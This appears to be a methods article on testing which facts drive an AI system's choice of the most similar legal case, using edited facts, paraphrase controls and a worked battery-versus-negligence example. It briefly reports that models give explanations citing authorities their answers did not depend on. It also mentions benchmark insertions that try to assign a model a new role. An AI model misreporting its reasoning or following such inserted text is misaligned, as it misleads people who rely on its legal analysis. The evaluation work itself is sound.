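# Editing Case Facts to Find What Drives an AI System's Legal Similarity Choices

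## Legal similarity choices and why researchers edit the facts

A legal similarity choice is an AI system's choice of which past case is most like a given one. The system may pick one of two cases or rank a longer list. Courts reason from past cases and lawyers search for them with software, so it matters what the choice depends on. It could depend on the legally relevant facts, but it could also depend on names, phrasing and subject matter that happen to accompany them. Researchers can check by changing one fact in a case, asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

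One man walks out of a shop with an unpaid coat over his arm, meaning to keep it. Another walks out with an unpaid coat because he has forgotten he is carrying it. Descriptions of the two incidents would share nearly every word. But theft generally requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property permanently, so only the first man is a thief.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (Britain, 1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co.* (New York, 1916), a motorist was hurt when a wheel on his new car collapsed. The two stories have almost no vocabulary in common, but both courts had to decide whether a careless manufacturer is liable to an injured person with whom it had no contract.

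### What likeness does in legal reasoning

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's decision binds lower courts in later cases with "the same" facts. The later court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property he holds for somebody else. Suppose a court has ruled that a recipient who paid nothing must return the property. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since pledged the property as security for a loan. The court may let this recipient keep it, as long as its narrower ruling would still support the result of the earlier case.

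When no precedent covers the facts, lawyers argue by analogy from a similar case. An analogy supports one side's argument but does not bind the court. Formal justice, the idea that courts should treat like cases alike, is part of the justification for relying on earlier decisions.

Comparing cases requires a standard of similarity. Overall resemblance is not enough, because no two cases are identical and any two have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of knives, which are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. The question of which of two cases is more like a third therefore has no correct legal answer until someone names the issue.

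Besides legal search, AI safety research gives a reason to care whether AI systems keep to such a standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using legal rules and methods to steer AI systems. One is to build up repositories of past decisions that guide a system in new situations. A system that matched new situations to old decisions by their wording would take its guidance from the wrong ones. Kolt and colleagues doubt that present systems can make the normative judgments that legal analogy requires.

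### Triplets, rankings, prompts and embeddings

A triplet consists of an anchor, which is the case in hand, and two candidates. The model must choose the candidate closer to the anchor. In one task from *LAiW* (2023), a Chinese benchmark of legal tasks, the model receives three descriptions of facts, A, B and C, and must reply with the letter B or C, whichever case is more similar to A. The prompt doesn't name a legal issue, so the model has to infer one from the facts or compare the cases without one.

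Psychologists have long used triplets to study how people organise concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave each of 77 models 35,000 triplets of everyday things such as lions, banjos and cars. They found that the anchored question gave results comparable to those of the "odd one out" question, in which none of the three items is the anchor. The anchored question is more natural for law, since a lawyer starts from a client's case and looks for others like it.

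A ranking task still has one anchor, but the model orders many candidates by their similarity to it. For *UK-PRBENCH*, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026) took paragraphs from British judgments that cite an earlier case, hid the citations, and had models rank 8,739 candidate paragraphs. A model did well if it ranked the paragraph the judge had cited near the top. The best set-up ranked that paragraph first for only about half of the queries. The benchmark uses citation to define the correct answer, which is close to legal similarity but not the same, because judges also cite cases to distinguish them.

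The models in *UK-PRBENCH* did not answer a question in words. Each turned every paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a program computed how close the lists were. The usual measure for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program then sorts the candidates from the highest value to the lowest. Embeddings can settle a triplet too: compute the cosine between the anchor and each candidate, and take the larger. And a chatbot can rank a list if a prompt tells it to. So the format of the question and the method of answering are separate decisions, and a study should report both.

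When researchers edit facts, it matters whether they measure similarity by prompting the model for a choice or by comparing embeddings. A prompted choice is a single letter, so a small shift in the model's leaning is invisible until the letter changes. Embedding closeness is a number, so even slight shifts are visible. But embeddings can be insensitive to the small words that decide a case. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a sentence saying that additional grant money "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" produced a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences produced 0.98, so the negation scored as closer than the near-synonym. The example covers only one sentence about grants and one embedding model, but in a statement of facts, the difference between consent and no consent is often a single "not".

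Researchers could also try to measure similarity from a model's internal activations. Studdiford and colleagues used prompts instead, because nobody has a general method for locating the parts that carry knowledge of concepts across different families of models. Prompting also lets people and models take the same test.

### Material and immaterial facts

A material fact is one that can change the legal result under the rule at issue. American courts use nearly the same definition to decide whether a case needs a trial. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the Supreme Court held that "the substantive law will identify which facts are material", and that only disputes over facts that might affect the outcome under that law prevent a judgment without trial.

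Whether a fact is material depends on the rule at issue. The shopper's state of mind is material to a charge of theft, but not to a suit by the shop to get its coat back, because the coat belongs to the shop whatever he intended. The price of the coat has no bearing on whether he stole it, but it can decide how serious the offence is where a statute grades theft by value. A claimant's ethnicity is immaterial to almost any contract dispute but central to a claim of racial discrimination. Nobody can therefore draw up a list of material facts for law in general and test a model against it.

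Even when the rule is fixed, people can disagree about how to describe a fact. In the trust example, the recipient's failure to pay is plainly material, but the material fact could be that she gave nothing at all, that she gave too little, or that the trustee could have got a better price elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all of these descriptions are true of the case. Without the court's own reasoning there is no principled way to choose between them, and they can lead to different results when a later recipient pays a token sum. In a test, changing "paid nothing" to "paid the full market price" is material on every reading, but changing it to "paid one pound" is material only on some, so a model that ignores the second edit has not clearly made a mistake.

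### What a single choice leaves open

Suppose the anchor is the man who took the coat to keep it, and the candidates are a woman who took a jacket from another shop to keep it and a tenant who stopped paying rent. Any model will pick the jacket case. That case shares the anchor's vocabulary, topic, likely outcome and legal elements of theft (the conditions the rule requires), so researchers can't tell from the correct answer which of these led the model to choose it.

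Real case collections have the same problem on a large scale. In *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role*, Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026) ranked 1,727 earlier Indian judgments for each of 237 new ones. One of their methods, TF-IDF, only compares the words in two documents, giving rare words more weight. It scored 0.74 on mean reciprocal rank, which reaches 1 when a judgment the court cited always comes first. Their final four-stage system scored 0.61, although it adds a legal language model that compares the facts of the new case with the reasoning of each earlier one, and then other pairs of sections. Not all word-matching methods did well, and BM25 scored only 0.43. Still, a method with no representation of law can look fairly competent at finding precedents, because cases on the same legal point tend to use the same words.

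Textual similarity and legal relevance don't always coincide, and this matters in practice. Sha and colleagues found that similarity in the statutes two judgments cite does little to separate relevant precedents from irrelevant ones. *LegalPincite* (2026), another retrieval dataset, compared each query in a sample with 471,000 paragraphs and found that for about 67% of the queries, some irrelevant paragraph matched the wording better than any relevant one did. The sample was small, about 70 queries judging by the number of comparisons. A few close matches are to be expected among so many irrelevant paragraphs, but a search tool works with pools of that size.

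One remedy is to select harder cases. *RLJP* (2025), a system for predicting judgments, uses "confusable cases", which have very similar facts but different legal outcomes. To find them, it takes a case with one judgment and searches the cases with a different judgment for the one with the closest embedding. *UK-PRBENCH* likewise includes wrong answers from the same judgment as the right answer, so topic alone is not enough to identify the right one. Selection helps, but two real cases that look alike still differ in dozens of details, any of which may have affected the model's choice.

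### Changing one fact

Editing gets around this because the researcher creates the difference instead of searching for it. In this example, the coat case is still the anchor, and the man means to keep the coat. In one candidate case, a customer absent-mindedly wears a scarf out of a shop without paying. In the other, an office worker slips a colleague's watch into her bag and sells it. The scarf case resembles the anchor in setting and wording, but the watch case is closer under the law of theft because it shares the intention. The researcher then changes one fact in the anchor, so that the man no longer remembers he has the coat, and leaves the candidates alone.

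| What the choice depends on | Choice before the edit | Choice after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and general wording | scarf | scarf |
| Intention, under the rule on theft | watch | scarf |

Only one of the two explanations predicts that the edit will change the model's choice. The researcher writes down both predictions before running the test. Further edits, to the man's name or the colour of the coat, should not change the choice. If they do, the model is reacting to any change in the facts, and the result for intention is little evidence that intention drives the choice.

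Removing the intention also turns a conviction into an acquittal, so a model that simply grouped cases by likely outcome would pass the test. To tell whether the model is responding to the outcome or to the missing legal element, the researcher needs a second edit that leads to acquittal for a different reason, such as a shop assistant telling the man he could have the coat, and a candidate case where the charge fails for that same reason.

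A clean edit is hard to write because the new fact has to fit the rest of the story. *PROSE* (2026), which concerns criminal charges and not similarity, uses a language model to rewrite the facts so that one legal condition fails, while keeping as much of the original as possible. For example, a claim of self-defence has to use the original people and order of events. The rewritten text may not contain phrases such as "not guilty", which would give the answer away. An automatic review sends faulty versions back for up to two rounds of correction.

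Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a large test around the same contrast. Some of their edits should change the legal answer (intentional to negligent conduct, more or less severe harm) and others should not (a paraphrase, the defendant's wealth, a misleading reference to the wrong statute). When given the cases directly, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its prediction when an edit should have changed it, but 0.06 for keeping its prediction when a misleading insertion should have changed nothing. Their basic formula for edits that should change the answer counts a change in any direction as a success, so they score the correctness of the new statutes separately. Their models predicted statutes and sentences. A model might do that well and still compare cases by their wording, or the reverse, so the scores do not carry over to similarity choices.

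A model's explanation of why it chose the watch may not show what decided the choice, so researchers edit the facts instead of simply asking. The legal writing on which models train is full of good explanations that mention intention, and a model can produce one even when the wording decided its choice. Two audits from 2026 found models naming authorities on which their answers did not depend. Courts, too, often announce an analogy without stating the principle behind it, and people mostly draw analogies directly from one case to another without consciously consulting a principle. Editing the facts tests the model's behaviour without relying on an explanation. If researchers remove the man's intention from the anchor and the model still picks the watch, then intention did not decide that choice, whatever the model wrote about it. If the choice changes, and edits without legal weight do not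 change it, the model's answer depended on intention or on something that changed along with it. The test does not show how the model got from the facts to the answer.

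## One battery case edited fact by fact

The coat case depended on a single state of mind, but a civil claim with several elements allows more edits. Battery is a good example because US tort law (the law of wrongs for which one person can sue another) defines it briefly and includes a closely related claim, negligence. The three cases below and their model scores are invented for illustration, but the answer key comes from the law.

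Case A is the anchor:

> On 4 March, Anna Reed was lifting weights at a gym in Dayton, Ohio. A trainer, Mark Olsen, said she was holding the bar wrong. She told him not to touch her. He gripped her forearm and turned it hard to correct the hold. She sprained her wrist.

Case B:

> Ruth Keller saw a physiotherapist, Alan Price, about a stiff neck. He offered to manipulate it by hand. She refused and said she only wanted exercises. He took her head in his hands and turned it. Her neck hurt for two weeks.

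Case C:

> Joan Marsh was stretching at a gym. An employee, Peter Lund, came past with a pile of towels and was not looking where he was going. He walked into her and knocked her over. She sprained her wrist.

Case C shares its setting, injury and last sentence with the anchor, case A. Case B happens in a clinic and shares few of A's words, but in both A and B a professional deliberately touched someone who had just refused. The model is asked which case is closer to A on the question of what the woman can sue for. Without that qualification, C would be a good answer, since a gym's insurer might well file A and C together. Each version goes to the model twice, with the order of B and C swapped, in case the model favours the first option.

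### What battery and negligence require

Courts often take the definition of battery from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute. St. Thomas University's *Orientation Materials August 2017 Case Reading* (2017) reprints an opinion that quotes the rule. Under this rule, the defendant must act intending to cause a harmful or offensive contact, or the fear of one, and a harmful contact must result. The other person must not have consented, or must have consented only because of fraud or duress. A parallel rule covers contact that is offensive but not harmful.

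The opinion comes from *Garratt v. Dailey* (Washington, 1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down. The court held that he had the intent required for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

American courts disagree about whether the defendant must intend harm or offence, or only a contact that turns out to be harmful or offensive. California's jury instruction, reproduced in Nakase Wade's *1300. Battery*, requires an intent to harm or offend. Olsen may not have had that intent in the anchor, because he wanted to improve Reed's lifting. The American Law Institute describes a similar difficulty in an Ohio lawsuit, in which a law professor accused a colleague of grabbing his shoulder tightly and the colleague replied that he had touched him only to guide him to the faculty lounge. In the anchor,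 Reed's refusal removes most of the doubt. A trainer who takes hold of a woman's arm just after she has told him not to touch her can be almost certain that the touch will offend her, and under *Garratt* that knowledge counts as intent.

Negligence does not require intention. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused her actual harm. Nolo, a publisher of legal self-help guides, says in its *Battery Definition* that unintentional contact is not battery, however careless the behaviour or severe the injury, though it might be negligence.

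So C is a negligence case and B is a battery case. According to teaching notes from the LSU Law Center, forcing refused treatment on a patient can be battery even if the treatment helps. But the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 530A. Medical Battery* (2025) lists harm to the patient as an element, so the patient in B has a sore neck for two weeks.

### The answer key

Each target edit replaces one sentence of the anchor and leaves the candidates alone.

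| Fact | Original sentence | Edited sentence | Expected move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | He gripped her forearm and turned it hard to correct the hold. | He tripped over his untied lace and fell hard against her forearm. | toward C |
| Consent | She told him not to touch her. | She asked him to move her arm. | toward C |
| Damages | She sprained her wrist. | She was not hurt. | toward B |

If the trainer stumbles, he intends no contact, so the battery claim fails and Reed can sue only for negligence, like the woman in C. The untied lace matters because a fall that was nobody's fault would not be a tort, and then neither candidate would be a good match.

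The request for a correction also defeats the battery claim. Reed can still argue that Olsen turned her arm carelessly, which is why the original sentence includes the word "hard". This prediction is less certain than the one for the stumble, because the trainer, like the physiotherapist, still handles his client on purpose, and the model has to infer that he was careless.

Removing the injury instead defeats the negligence claim, which requires actual harm. Battery survives as an offensive contact, but only if the grip was offensive by a reasonable standard. The American Law Institute's *§ 103. Battery* (2015), a draft for a newer Restatement, defines an offensive contact mainly as one that offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity". Its commentary adds that it is not enough for the claimant to be offended by an unconsented touch. A hard grip straight after a refusal very probably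 meets that test. If the anchor had described a light tap on the shoulder, which might not meet it, removing the injury could have left Reed with no claim.

Another weakness of the damages edit is that it deletes the one sentence A and C have in common, so a model that merely matches words would also move toward B. An extra version, "She bruised her elbow", tests for this by removing the shared sentence while leaving Reed with an injury and both claims. If this version moves the choice as far as "She was not hurt" does, the model was responding to the sprained wrist as a detail and not to the existence of harm.

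### When an edit moves the model but not its answer

The damages edit removes the injury, which favors B. A model that interprets the anchor correctly has already chosen B before the edit, so its answer stays the same whether or not it detects that the injury is missing.

Write the model's leaning as the log-odds of choosing B over C:

$$s=\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(C)},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The model answers B when $s$ is above zero. Suppose $s=3$ for the original anchor, so the model chooses B about 95% of the time. If the damages edit adds 1, $s$ rises to 4 and the model chooses B 98% of the time. The flip rate is zero, so a researcher who records only the letters would wrongly conclude that harm has no influence on this model.

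An anchor with unclear intent solves the problem. The sentence about the grip becomes "He reached for the bar and his hand closed on her forearm." Olsen may have meant to take hold of her, or he may have reached without looking. Reed can argue battery with or without the sprain, but she can argue negligence only with it. If this anchor starts at $s=-0.5$, the model chooses B 38% of the time. The same shift of 1 raises that to 62%, which changes the preferred answer from C to B.

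Researchers can also measure the leaning directly when a model makes its scores available. *PROSE* does this for criminal charges by subtracting the model's score for "not established" from its score for "established". It uses this margin to study the model's internal workings alongside its yes-or-no verdicts. When only answers are available, researchers can estimate the leaning by asking the same question many times. With the invented numbers above, distinguishing the shift from chance would take roughly 300 answers per version for the firm anchor and about 30 for the unclear one.

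With the unclear anchor, lawyers may disagree about which candidate is closer before any edit, so the answer key can give only the direction in which an edit should shift the answer. A model that rates the candidates as almost equally close will also change its answer for trivial reasons more often, so the test has to include the immaterial edits on both the unclear anchor and the firm one.

### Edits that should change nothing

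| Detail | Edit to the anchor |
|---|---|
| Names | Anna Reed becomes Carol Webb, and Mark Olsen becomes Paul Grant |
| Date | 4 March becomes 9 October |
| Town | Dayton becomes Toledo |
| Sentence order | The story opens with "Anna Reed sprained her wrist on 4 March while lifting weights at a gym in Dayton, Ohio", and the other sentences follow in their old order |
| Register | "A trainer, Mark Olsen, reckoned she'd got hold of the bar wrong. She told him to keep his hands off. He took her forearm and turned it hard to sort out her hold." |

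Edits meant to be immaterial can easily become material by accident. The new city, Toledo, is also in Ohio because states differ on the intent that battery requires. The new names suggest the same sex and ethnic background as the originals, so that the edit doesn't also test demographics. The reordered version mentions the sprain early but keeps Reed's refusal before the grip, because if she objected only afterwards, she would not have refused the contact that hurt her. The informal version avoids "grabbed" and "yanked", which come naturally in casual speech but make the trainer sound hostile, and hostility bears on intent.

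Rewording alone can change a model's answer, so each target edit also needs a matching edit that rewords the same sentence without changing the fact. For the consent edit, this could be "She said he must not touch her." The other edits don't test this, because the changes to names, date and town don't affect the sentences that the target edits replace, and the informal version rewords several sentences at once.

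Chen and colleagues' test concerns Chinese criminal statutes. They sort its edits into nine classes, most of which have a counterpart in the battery case.

| Class of edit | Examples from Chen and colleagues | Counterpart in the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| *Should not change the prediction* | | |
| Extra-legal factors | defendant's gender or wealth, level of court | a name that signals the trainer's background |
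| Surface form | paraphrase, reordering, change of style | sentence order, register |
| Governing rule | fabricated authority, wrong charge name | a stray reference to a law on gym licences |
| Fact extraction | immaterial facts, legally equivalent descriptions | date, town |
| Conclusion | irrelevant expert opinion, order to reach a verdict | the gym manager's view that nobody is to blame |
| *Should change the prediction* | | |
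| Elements of the offence | conduct, causation, severity of harm | no injury |
| Mental state | intentional or negligent, knowing or unknowing | the stumble |
| Exceptions and conditions | self-defence, surrender to the police | the request for a correction |
| Similar statutes | theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | battery or negligence, the choice between B and C |

The fit is loose for consent, which the Restatement treats as part of the definition of battery and not as an exception to it. The damages edit shows a bigger difference. Chen and colleagues classify an edit by whether it changes the correct legal label. The anchor is a battery with or without the sprain, so if the label is "battery", the edit belongs in the should-not-change group and a good model should keep the same prediction. For a similarity choice, the same edit should still shift the model's leaning toward B. Two groups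 are enough to test a prediction, but a similarity test also needs an expected direction for each edit and a record of the model's leaning before the edit.

Their dataset also bundles edits. Its sample record, a bribery case, adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to the police all at once, so any of them could be responsible for a changed prediction. A breakdown by category suggests that this record is not unusual. The legal label changed in 41.5% of the 65 instances with edited expression and in 55.2% of the 29 with added noise. Rewording cannot change which statute applies, so the instances whose label changed presumably also contained a material edit.

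The published should-not-change scores also do not cover the whole upper half of the table. They come from four kinds of text inserted to mislead the model: fabricated authority, demands for a verdict, attempts to assign the model a new role, and imitations of the answer format. These scores are little evidence of how a model handles a new name or date.

### Rules for writing the edits

An edit should change one element at a time. *Causal Inference with Legal Texts* (Soh, 2021) illustrates why with the example of whether a guilty plea shortens a sentence. Defendants who plead guilty may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect the sentence, such as age, and nobody can observe the same defendant doing both. Researchers can, however, give a model both versions of a case and keep everything else fixed. They lose that advantage if the edit changes two things. For example, "She asked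 him to move her arm, and he did so gently" introduces both consent and care, and a gentle trainer is probably not negligent either.

But holding everything else fixed can make the case contradict itself. If the anchor also said that Reed complained to the manager about being ignored, the consent edit would have to change that sentence too. The rule is to change whatever the new fact makes impossible and leave the rest. *PROSE* makes this a planning step in which a model, before rewriting anything, lists the facts that the edit may not contradict, such as a stated age, a sum of money or the number of criminal acts. The new fact must also come at the right time and cover every act that would establish the charge by itself. In the battery case, forgiveness the next day would not be consent, and if Olsen had gripped Reed's arm twice, one stumble would not account for both grips.

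The edited text should not announce the legal result. Words such as "accidentally", "negligently" and "without consent" let a model match labels instead of reading the facts, so the stumble sentence only describes a man tripping over his lace. *PROSE* bans phrases like "not guilty" for the same reason, but when the edit makes the defendant mentally incapable, the instructions require the new text to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation. Edits about culpability, which include those about mental incapacity, make up 46.5% of the pairs. A model could learn to acquit whenever a psychiatric evaluation appears, whatever its findings. Including some cases in which the evaluation finds the defendant sane would prevent this.

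Length should match as well. In the table of target edits, each pair of sentences has the same number of words (12, 7 and 4), so a model cannot react to a difference in length. The instructions for the main pairs in *PROSE* call for minimal changes but set no length target. The instructions for a smaller dataset, in which a model deletes evidence from a case, do include one. A deletion that leaves enough evidence for the charge should remove about as much text as one that doesn't, although legal sufficiency takes priority over an exact match.

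Edits should also run in both directions. The researcher should write some anchors as accidents and edit them into deliberate grips, and do the reverse for others. If every edit ran the same way, all the edited texts would describe accidents, and any awkwardness left by editing would be a clue to which version was which. Relabeling which version of an existing anchor is the original doesn't help, because the texts stay the same.

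*PROSE* may show what happens when all the edits run in one direction, since each of its edits turns an established charge into one that is not established. Two models trained on these pairs scored almost 99% on unseen pairs. On separate tests with deleted evidence, their accuracy was about 50%, and they accepted the charge in 94% to 97% of the cases that lacked sufficient evidence. The researchers suspect that the models learned patterns in how the dataset was built. Another possible explanation is that the pairs add facts that excuse the defendant, while the evidence tests remove facts that incriminate him. Learning to spot added excuses does not necessarily teach a model to notice missing evidence. Pairs edited in both directions would help to separate the two explanations.

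The researcher can also edit the candidates. If the patient in candidate B agrees to the manipulation, B is no longer a battery, and the system should become more likely to choose C. If candidate C is edited so that Lund shoves Marsh in anger, C becomes a battery in a gym with the same injury as the anchor, and the system should readily choose it.

The most informative version has both Reed and the patient in B consent. If only Reed consents, the choice should shift toward C. If the patient in B consents too, the anchor and B match on that point again, and the choice should shift some way back toward B. A model that has merely learned to associate the word "asked" with harmless accidents should not shift back. The law does not determine how large the shift should be, because all three women would now have, at most, a negligence claim.

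Lawyers should check the edits before they are given to a model. A layman who wants to remove the trainer's intent might write that the trainer honestly mistook Reed for a client who had asked for help. That edit would leave the intent in place, because the trainer still meant to grip the arm. The Association of American Law Schools' *Student Doctrinal Outline at End of Battery* (2021) states that good faith and mistake do not negate intent, and gives the example of a hunter who shot a dog that he took for a wolf.

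The review in *PROSE* is a good model for the number of items checked and the independence of the reviewers. Eight master's students in criminal law checked 12,564 candidate pairs, two students to each pair, without seeing each other's decisions. They agreed on 88% of the pairs, and a law professor with 13 years of experience in the field settled the other 1,492. But the students could see the intended legal route, because part of their job was to confirm that the edit followed it. For a similarity test, it would be better to hide the expected answer and ask each lawyer which way the edit should move the choice. If the lawyers can't agree on the direction, the item should not count against a model.

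### When a model writes the edits

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a model to do it. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the errors of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. In one task, the model rewrote sentences to express a different relation between two named things. In a hand check of 100 rewrites, the most common errors were reversing the roles of the two things and expressing the new relation between the wrong things. In the battery case, reversing the roles would produce "He told her not to touch him". That sentence is fluent and the same length as the original, but it removes Reed's refusal without saying that she consented.

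The quality of the rewrites also depended on how well GPT-3.5 could do the task. It was about 93% accurate at judging whether a text is positive or negative, and adding its rewrites to the training data improved smaller models by about 11 points. It scored 22% on the hardest dataset of relations, and its rewrites made the smaller models about 4 points worse. Models have improved a lot since then, so these error rates are out of date, but the dependence is still a problem for a legal test. A model that can't work out why consent matters will probably write poor consent edits, and the model under test may have the same weakness.

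Edits written by more recent models still need checking. For *PROSE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the edits and automatically reviewed them, so the review could miss errors that came from the model's own misreading of a case or the law. Human reviewers then rejected 1,086 of the pairs that had passed, about 9%. Some of the rejected edits left another criminal act untouched, contradicted the source, needed a further legal doctrine to work, or required a substantial rewrite of the case.

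Models also produce repetitive edits. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured some relations when it could choose the new relation itself. A model repeatedly asked to remove a trainer's intention may keep making him stumble, and the test would measure how its successor reacts to stumbling. *PROSE* counters this by steering the writer toward legal routes that the dataset still lacks, and tries self-defence or incapacity before the easier route of negating an element of the offence. For the battery case, a researcher could ask for a trainer who is pushed by another client, one who faints, and one who reaches for a falling weight, and have the lawyers confirm which were careless. The trainer who faints without warning probably was not careless, so his case would test the loss of the battery claim but would not supply the negligence claim that makes C a good match.

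## The patient-gender study and the need for a paraphrase control

Editing a fact in a case also changes the wording, even when lawyers have checked the edit, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much this matters in medicine. They took 919 exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, leaving out those in which gender was clinically relevant. They then swapped every gendered term, changing "he" to "she", for example. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

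This apparent gender bias may only be sensitivity to rewording. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence of each original question while keeping its meaning, and the small model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions. If gender had no effect beyond rewording, a gap at least this large between the change rates for gender edits and rewording would still occur by chance about 27% of the time.

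A larger model changed its answers less often, 7.4% of the time after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of gender. But in both models, rewording alone changed nearly as many answers as the gender swap did.

### Every edit also changes the wording

A researcher can change a patient's gender only by editing the text, for example by replacing "male" with "female", changing the pronouns, or changing a first name. Each version of the edit also alters details unrelated to gender, such as how common the words are. Statisticians call the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". If a model responds differently to different versions, the assumption fails and "the effect of gender" has no single value. Every edit is then a compound treatment,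 which combines the intended change with the wording used to make it.

One remedy is to try many versions and see whether the effect holds across them, as with the trainer who stumbles, is pushed or reaches for a falling weight. Yang and colleagues instead measure the effect of rewording alone, which they liken to a placebo, and test whether the target edit has a larger effect.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the target edit. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the patient description, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavily rewritten paragraph could therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a large edit with a light paraphrase could suggest an effect that isn't there.

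### Flip rate, divergence and the paired test

The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes. It is easy to compute for any model, but it misses any shift in probability that does not cross the decision boundary (one half when there are two options), as with the damages edit on the firm anchor.

Jensen-Shannon divergence catches such shifts because it compares the probabilities themselves. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, $Q$ its probabilities afterwards, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

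$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if all the probability moves from one answer to another. For the damages edit, it is 0.005 on the firm anchor, where candidate B's probability rises from 95% to 98%, and 0.044 on the unclear anchor, where it rises from 38% to 62%.

For the paired test, the researcher computes two divergences for each item $i$, one between the original and the target edit and one between the original and the paraphrase, and subtracts:

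$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{JSD}(P_i,Q_i^{\text{target}})-\mathrm{JSD}(P_i,Q_i^{\text{paraphrase}}).$$

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some items are unstable under any change, and the subtraction removes much of that instability. The flip rate is one number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues test it with a bootstrap, redrawing the items at random 1,000 times and counting how often the excess over the paraphrase disappears.

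Divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. When the researcher has predicted a direction, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression on the log-odds. The simplest version is the average difference in log-odds between the target edit and the paraphrase, signed so that a shift in the predicted direction is positive.

Researchers have to estimate a model's leaning from repeated answers when the company does not release answer probabilities, or when the model reasons at length before answering and so has no useful probability at the start. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study. A model that leans 60% toward B might answer B almost every time at temperature zero, which would hide the leaning that the test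 is supposed to measure.

Small samples also exaggerate divergence, since two sets of ten answers to the same prompt will often differ by chance. To account for this, Yang and colleagues pool the answers to two versions, randomly split them into two new sets 10,000 times, and count how often the new sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

### Which effects survived the control

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a paraphrase control. They pooled results from 100 patient descriptions and ran one test for each combination of three yes-or-no treatment questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant. Swapping or removing gender never had a significant effect.

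All five significant results came from the smaller model and from an edit that added exclamations and words like "really". Yang and colleagues used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. With that threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results on average in 120 tests, so this effect is probably real. But the edit sometimes changed so much of a description that GPT-5.2 could not produce a paraphrase that changed as much, so the control was too mild for those descriptions.

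A control can also be too strict and hide real effects. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. The battery test could include a similar check by asking whether Olsen meant to touch Reed. If the model still answers yes after the stumble edit, it has missed the changed fact, and we can't use its unchanged similarity choice to judge how much weight it gives to intent.

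The method also detected a real gender effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the profession of each person in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man into a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a highly significant shift. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies (a standard deviation of 15 to 20) that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

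The direction of the shifts also matters for one of the study's null results. On 70 decision scenarios, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Neither this change nor any of 13 other demographic changes had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. But those tests compared only the size of the shifts. Paraphrases that raise and lower the log-odds equally often can cause shifts as large as those from a demographic edit, even though their average effect is near zero. The model could therefore still have a consistent racial bias.

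Young and Matthews (2026) found in *EQUITRIAGE* that a model can have a high flip rate with little directional bias. They swapped the gender of emergency patients and asked five models how urgent each case was. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, the highest rate of the five, but it underrated women almost as often as men (0.92 to 1). DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated women about twice as often as men.

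### The battery triplet with a control

Suppose researchers write 200 triplets like the battery example. The model initially chooses the battery candidate, B, in 150 and the negligence candidate, C, in 50. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Edit to the anchor | Answers changed, of 200 | Flip rate | Excess over paraphrase | B to C, of 150 | C to B, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 84 | 42% | 31 points | 76 | 8 |
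| Paraphrase | 22 | 11% | – | 12 | 10 |
| Names | 25 | 12.5% | 1.5 points | 14 | 11 |

The excess over the paraphrase is the model's feature sensitivity. It is 31 percentage points for intent and 1.5 for names.
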